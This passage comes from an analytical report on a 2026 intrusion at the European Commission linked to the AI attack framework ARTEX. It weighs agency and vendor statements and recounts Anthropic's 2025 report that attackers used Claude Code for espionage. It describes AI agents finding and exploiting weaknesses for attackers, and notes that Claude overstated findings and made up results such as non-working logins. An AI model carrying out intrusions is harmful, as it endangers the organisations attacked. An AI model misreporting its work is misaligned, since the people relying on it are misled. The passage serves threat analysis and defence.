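The attackers probably did not use the tool only to prepare, because preparation takes place on their own computers, where the victim cannot see it. If investigators recognised an AI tool, it was most likely because the tool had been active in the Commission's systems or had at least been used to try to get in. They could also have learned of it in another way, for example from files the attackers left open to the internet, as in the South Korean case. But ARTEX is designed to carry out the steps of an intrusion, so attackers who used it only to prepare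 would have left most of its functions unused.

If AI carried out many steps under human direction, a person chose the Commission as a target, set the goal and looked at the results, while software did most of the searching and testing. This is how ARTEX normally works. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported a similar case from Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike. An attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without saying how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a weakness. The attacker did very little, but without them nothing would have directed the agent at that organisation.

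The anonymous official's claim about ARTEX fits this reading, and so does CERT-EU's blog post of 4 November about ARTEX activity among the organisations it protects. Neither shows how many steps the tool completed at the Commission or how often a person corrected it.

If AI acted largely alone, a system either chose the Commission as its target on its own or pursued some vague goal for weeks with nobody steering it. This is possible in principle. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means.

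There is no public evidence that an unsupervised agent carried out the attack on the Commission. The internal threat assessment that Euronews' sources described fits a patient spy at least as well. The length of the attack doesn't show which it was either, since both software and people can keep trying for a month.

The balance between people and software can also change during an attack. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that the UK's cybersecurity agency found some recent attacks gave intruders a foothold for further activity by AI agents or people. An AI framework could therefore break into a network in an afternoon, and a person could then spend weeks exploring it by hand. Calling that whole attack "AI-generated" would be misleading, because the AI carried out only the break-in.

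### What British and American agencies reported

In the sixteen days after the Commission confirmed the attack, one British and two American agencies described the wider wave of attacks that used AI frameworks. Their statements show what is typical of such attacks, but are only weak evidence about the Commission's case, which they did not cover.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was the first to publish. On 24 November three of its officials published a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, with effects ranging from outages to intruders getting into systems, according to Johnson.

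Neither Johnson nor Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, gave a figure for the rise. Some of it may reflect security teams getting better at recognising such attacks, because many had never heard of ARTEX before October. But attacks probably increased too. As late as 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

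The NCSC officials wrote that the weaknesses were all familiar and that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. But an attacker could now search faster and more thoroughly, and keep going at low cost. The searching also creates a lot of suspicious activity that defenders can notice. Zorz (2026) wrote in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that attackers were trading "stealth for speed". The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be quieter.

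The NCSC sounded more alarmed a week later. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that evaluates AI models. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk.

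The two posts are consistent. The November post described what attackers were already doing, often with cheap models that anyone can download, while the December post described what the best models could do in a test. If cheap models gain similar abilities, attackers may start to use unfamiliar weaknesses too. In April, CERT-EU had already expected such abilities to spread to cheap models.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian government networks, largely agreed with the NCSC's November post. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) is dated 30 November and reached subscribers on 1 December. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It wrote that the frameworks let attackers target more organisations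 and try more ways in, but do not change their methods or the weaknesses they exploit.

CISA also wrote that the frameworks automate "stages" of an attack, which is closer to AI working under direction than to AI acting alone. It did not publish the number of incidents, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

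On 5 December the FBI widened its November alert on ARTEX to the whole class of tools (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The FBI wrote in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that such campaigns had targeted organisations around the world, including governments and police forces, since at least October. The date and type of victim fit the Commission, but also many other organisations. The FBI did not identify the attackers or specify which American agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

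"Super Intelligence" in the FBI's title means AI in general, because an executive order from the Trump administration directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CISA uses the same term. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but neither agency was claiming that the attackers had one.

The FBI called the attacks "largely automated", a phrase that doesn't specify what people still do. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary based on an article in The Hacker News, reported that people still pick the targets and supervise the tools. That may be the journalists' interpretation more than the FBI's finding, but it agrees with how ARTEX works and with the Argentine case. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC expected AI to make hostile groups faster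 and more efficient but thought it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

### Views from companies that sell protection

Martin's report on the Commission's confirmation quoted Shaun Williams, a senior director at the security company SentinelOne, who thought the use of ARTEX mattered less than the wide availability of such tools, which let attackers exploit weaknesses "faster, more effectively, cheaper, and with less skill than ever before". SentinelOne sells software that detects and blocks intrusions, so it gains customers when people worry about attacks. Williams was commenting on a general trend, and Martin did not report that Williams had inside knowledge of the Commission's investigation.

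*Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* (Knight, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, described attacks that unfold in seconds. He was speaking at a conference held by Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, and promoting one of its products, which uses mathematical proofs to check how AI agents behave.

At the same conference, Amazon Web Services and the security company Miggo said that organisations now have only hours before attackers exploit a flaw. They recommended first limiting the damage a flaw can do and installing the update later (Stevens, 2026, *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later*). The advice is reasonable when a flaw cannot be fixed quickly, but Miggo has a business interest in it.

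These figures measure different things. Schmidt's "seconds" presumably refers to single steps in an attack, while the "hours" refer to how long organisations have before somebody exploits a flaw. The FBI's widely repeated three hours is the time some intruders needed to gain privileged access. None of these figures comes from the Commission's case.

Amazon executives also disagreed slightly with the NCSC about how visible the attackers are. They said attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*). Both may be right, because an easily detected search can end with the theft of a genuine login, and an intruder who uses it may then look like any other employee.

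The companies' commercial interest is a reason to check their claims, but not to dismiss them. Amazon runs a large share of the world's rented computers and sees many attacks. It also agrees on speed and cost with the NCSC and CISA, which have no products to sell. Sources agree less on how bad things are overall. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some companies doing so blamed AI for the increase, but others disagreed.

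### Cheaper attacks against ordinary defences

The best argument that the AI tool mattered is that such tools reduce the skill and effort an attack takes. Before them, an organisation with a forgotten old system could hope that nobody skilled enough would take the trouble to look for it. The FBI had already warned that ARTEX users need only "minimal technical expertise", as Greig reported. The attacker's instructions in Loui's example were rudimentary, which supports this. According to Martin, the NCSC warned that attackers can now find in minutes a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

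However, the NCSC wrote that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. If attackers use familiar weaknesses, fixing one stops beginners and experts alike from using it, however many try. CISA's advice is therefore mostly old, and much of it matches what CERT-EU recommended in April. CISA also advises organisations to separate parts of their networks so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others, keep activity records where intruders cannot alter them, and rehearse their response to an attack.

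These measures are much easier to recommend than to apply to every system in a large institution. Organisations usually take weeks just to install updates. An attacker who can try every way in with little effort needs only one that somebody forgot to secure. The NCSC itself made a similar point, arguing that AI leaves less margin for error to organisations that neglect the basics.

Updates can also cause damage. Johnson wrote that recent outages in the United States appeared to result partly from a rush to fix flaws that AI had found. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compared the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away the brush. On this view, the rush to fix old weaknesses is disruptive now but leaves systems better protected.

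"Nearly everything" may also be an overstatement. The NCSC can only count attacks that somebody noticed, and noisy attacks on well-known weaknesses are the easiest to notice. A quieter group using an unknown flaw might not appear in its figures. Good practice may therefore stop a smaller share of all AI-assisted attacks than of those the NCSC has seen, though this does not make the advice wrong.

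Defenders might try to match the attackers' speed by automating their own response. The FBI recommended automating basic containment, such as cancelling stolen logins and isolating affected systems, and having staff review it afterwards. But David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that autonomous AI defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a fixed rule that cancels a stolen login is much simpler than an AI agent that decides what to switch off.

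Automatic containment might have helped the Commission, which took four days to confirm internally that it was under attack. It might also have locked staff out of Sysper because of a false alarm. An AI agent that is wrong most of the time can still be useful to an attacker, but a defender who wrongly shuts down a personnel system leaves thousands of people without it. The Commission's own precautions probably caused much of the disruption.

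The argument about cost better explains why so many organisations came under attack in the same few months, since the weaknesses had existed for years. The argument about ordinary practice is more useful to an organisation deciding what to do next. Neither shows whether the Commission could have prevented the October attack, because it has not disclosed how the attackers got in. If they used a familiar weakness, the tool may have mattered mainly because it found the weakness sooner than a person would have.

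An attack can also be serious without AI, and the use of AI alone is little indication of how much damage an attacker did. CERT-EU did not mention AI in its account of the large data theft in March. The only leak confirmed so far from the October attack is the EU Academy data, though investigators may still find more.

### Anthropic's account of a 2025 espionage campaign

The role of AI was also hard to measure in at least one earlier attack. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, Anthropic wrote that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

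Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign, which became famous for its automation. People still directed the AI by choosing the targets and stepping in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

Anthropic could make this estimate because the attackers were using its service, so it could see the instructions they sent, the model's replies and the time between them. A victim normally sees only what arrives at its own systems. Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

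Even with those records, the percentage is hard to interpret. Anthropic could not see work that the attackers did by hand or with other companies' software, so the true share may have been lower. The percentage also depends on what one counts. An AI agent may carry out thousands of small actions while a person makes five decisions, but one of those decisions is the choice of target, which matters more than almost any single action by the agent.

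Outside specialists raised other doubts. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would have let other companies look for the same attackers, so nobody could check its account independently. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told the technology site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic had to correct its first description of how fast the model had worked. It also had a commercial interest, because it presented the same abilities as a reason for defenders to use Claude.

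Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results, such as logins that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A year later, the doubt about whether AI could do so much of the work is much harder to sustain, because the Argentine case and the agencies' reports show that far cheaper models can now carry out much of an intrusion. But the doubts about measurement are still reasonable, and they apply more strongly to the Commission, which has published less than Anthropic did.

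### The evidence that is missing

To choose confidently between the three interpretations, investigators would need records of what people told the AI and what it did in response. Different organisations may hold parts of these records.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the AI model and its replies | How much the model decided, and how often a person stepped in | The company that ran the model, or only the attackers if they ran it themselves |
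| The attack framework's own records | The goal a person set and the steps the agents took | The attackers, or police and researchers who gain access to the attackers' server |
| Activity records from the Commission's systems | What the intruders did, when and how fast | The Commission and CERT-EU |
| Records of rented servers and payments | Who paid for the servers and for access to the model | Hosting and payment companies, which may have to give them to police |

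The Commission's records are the easiest to obtain, unless the intruders deleted them. They could show that the attack moved too fast for a person to have carried out every step. But speed alone would not prove that AI was involved, because ordinary programs are fast too. The records also could not easily show whether somebody was watching the agents and approving each stage.

The company that ran the model could best judge how much the AI tool mattered, as Anthropic's case shows, but nobody has publicly identified the model used against the Commission. Investigators mostly found Chinese models in copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled elsewhere. A Chinese company might not want to share its records with the EU, particularly while the press is reporting suspicions about China. The attackers may also have bought access through an illegal reseller, one of the cheap options that the NCSC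 mentioned, in which case the provider would have trouble telling customers apart. If they ran a downloadable model on their own computers, no provider would have any records.

In that case the best remaining source would be the attackers' own server. Police could seize it if they found it in a country willing to cooperate. Researchers might also find its contents by luck, as CrowdStrike did in the South Korean case.

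CERT-EU could still publish a technical account like the one it wrote about the March breach. That would probably establish whether an AI tool broke into the Commission's systems or only helped people do so. CERT-EU will probably not be able to show how often a person intervened unless it has also obtained records from the attackers or the model's provider.
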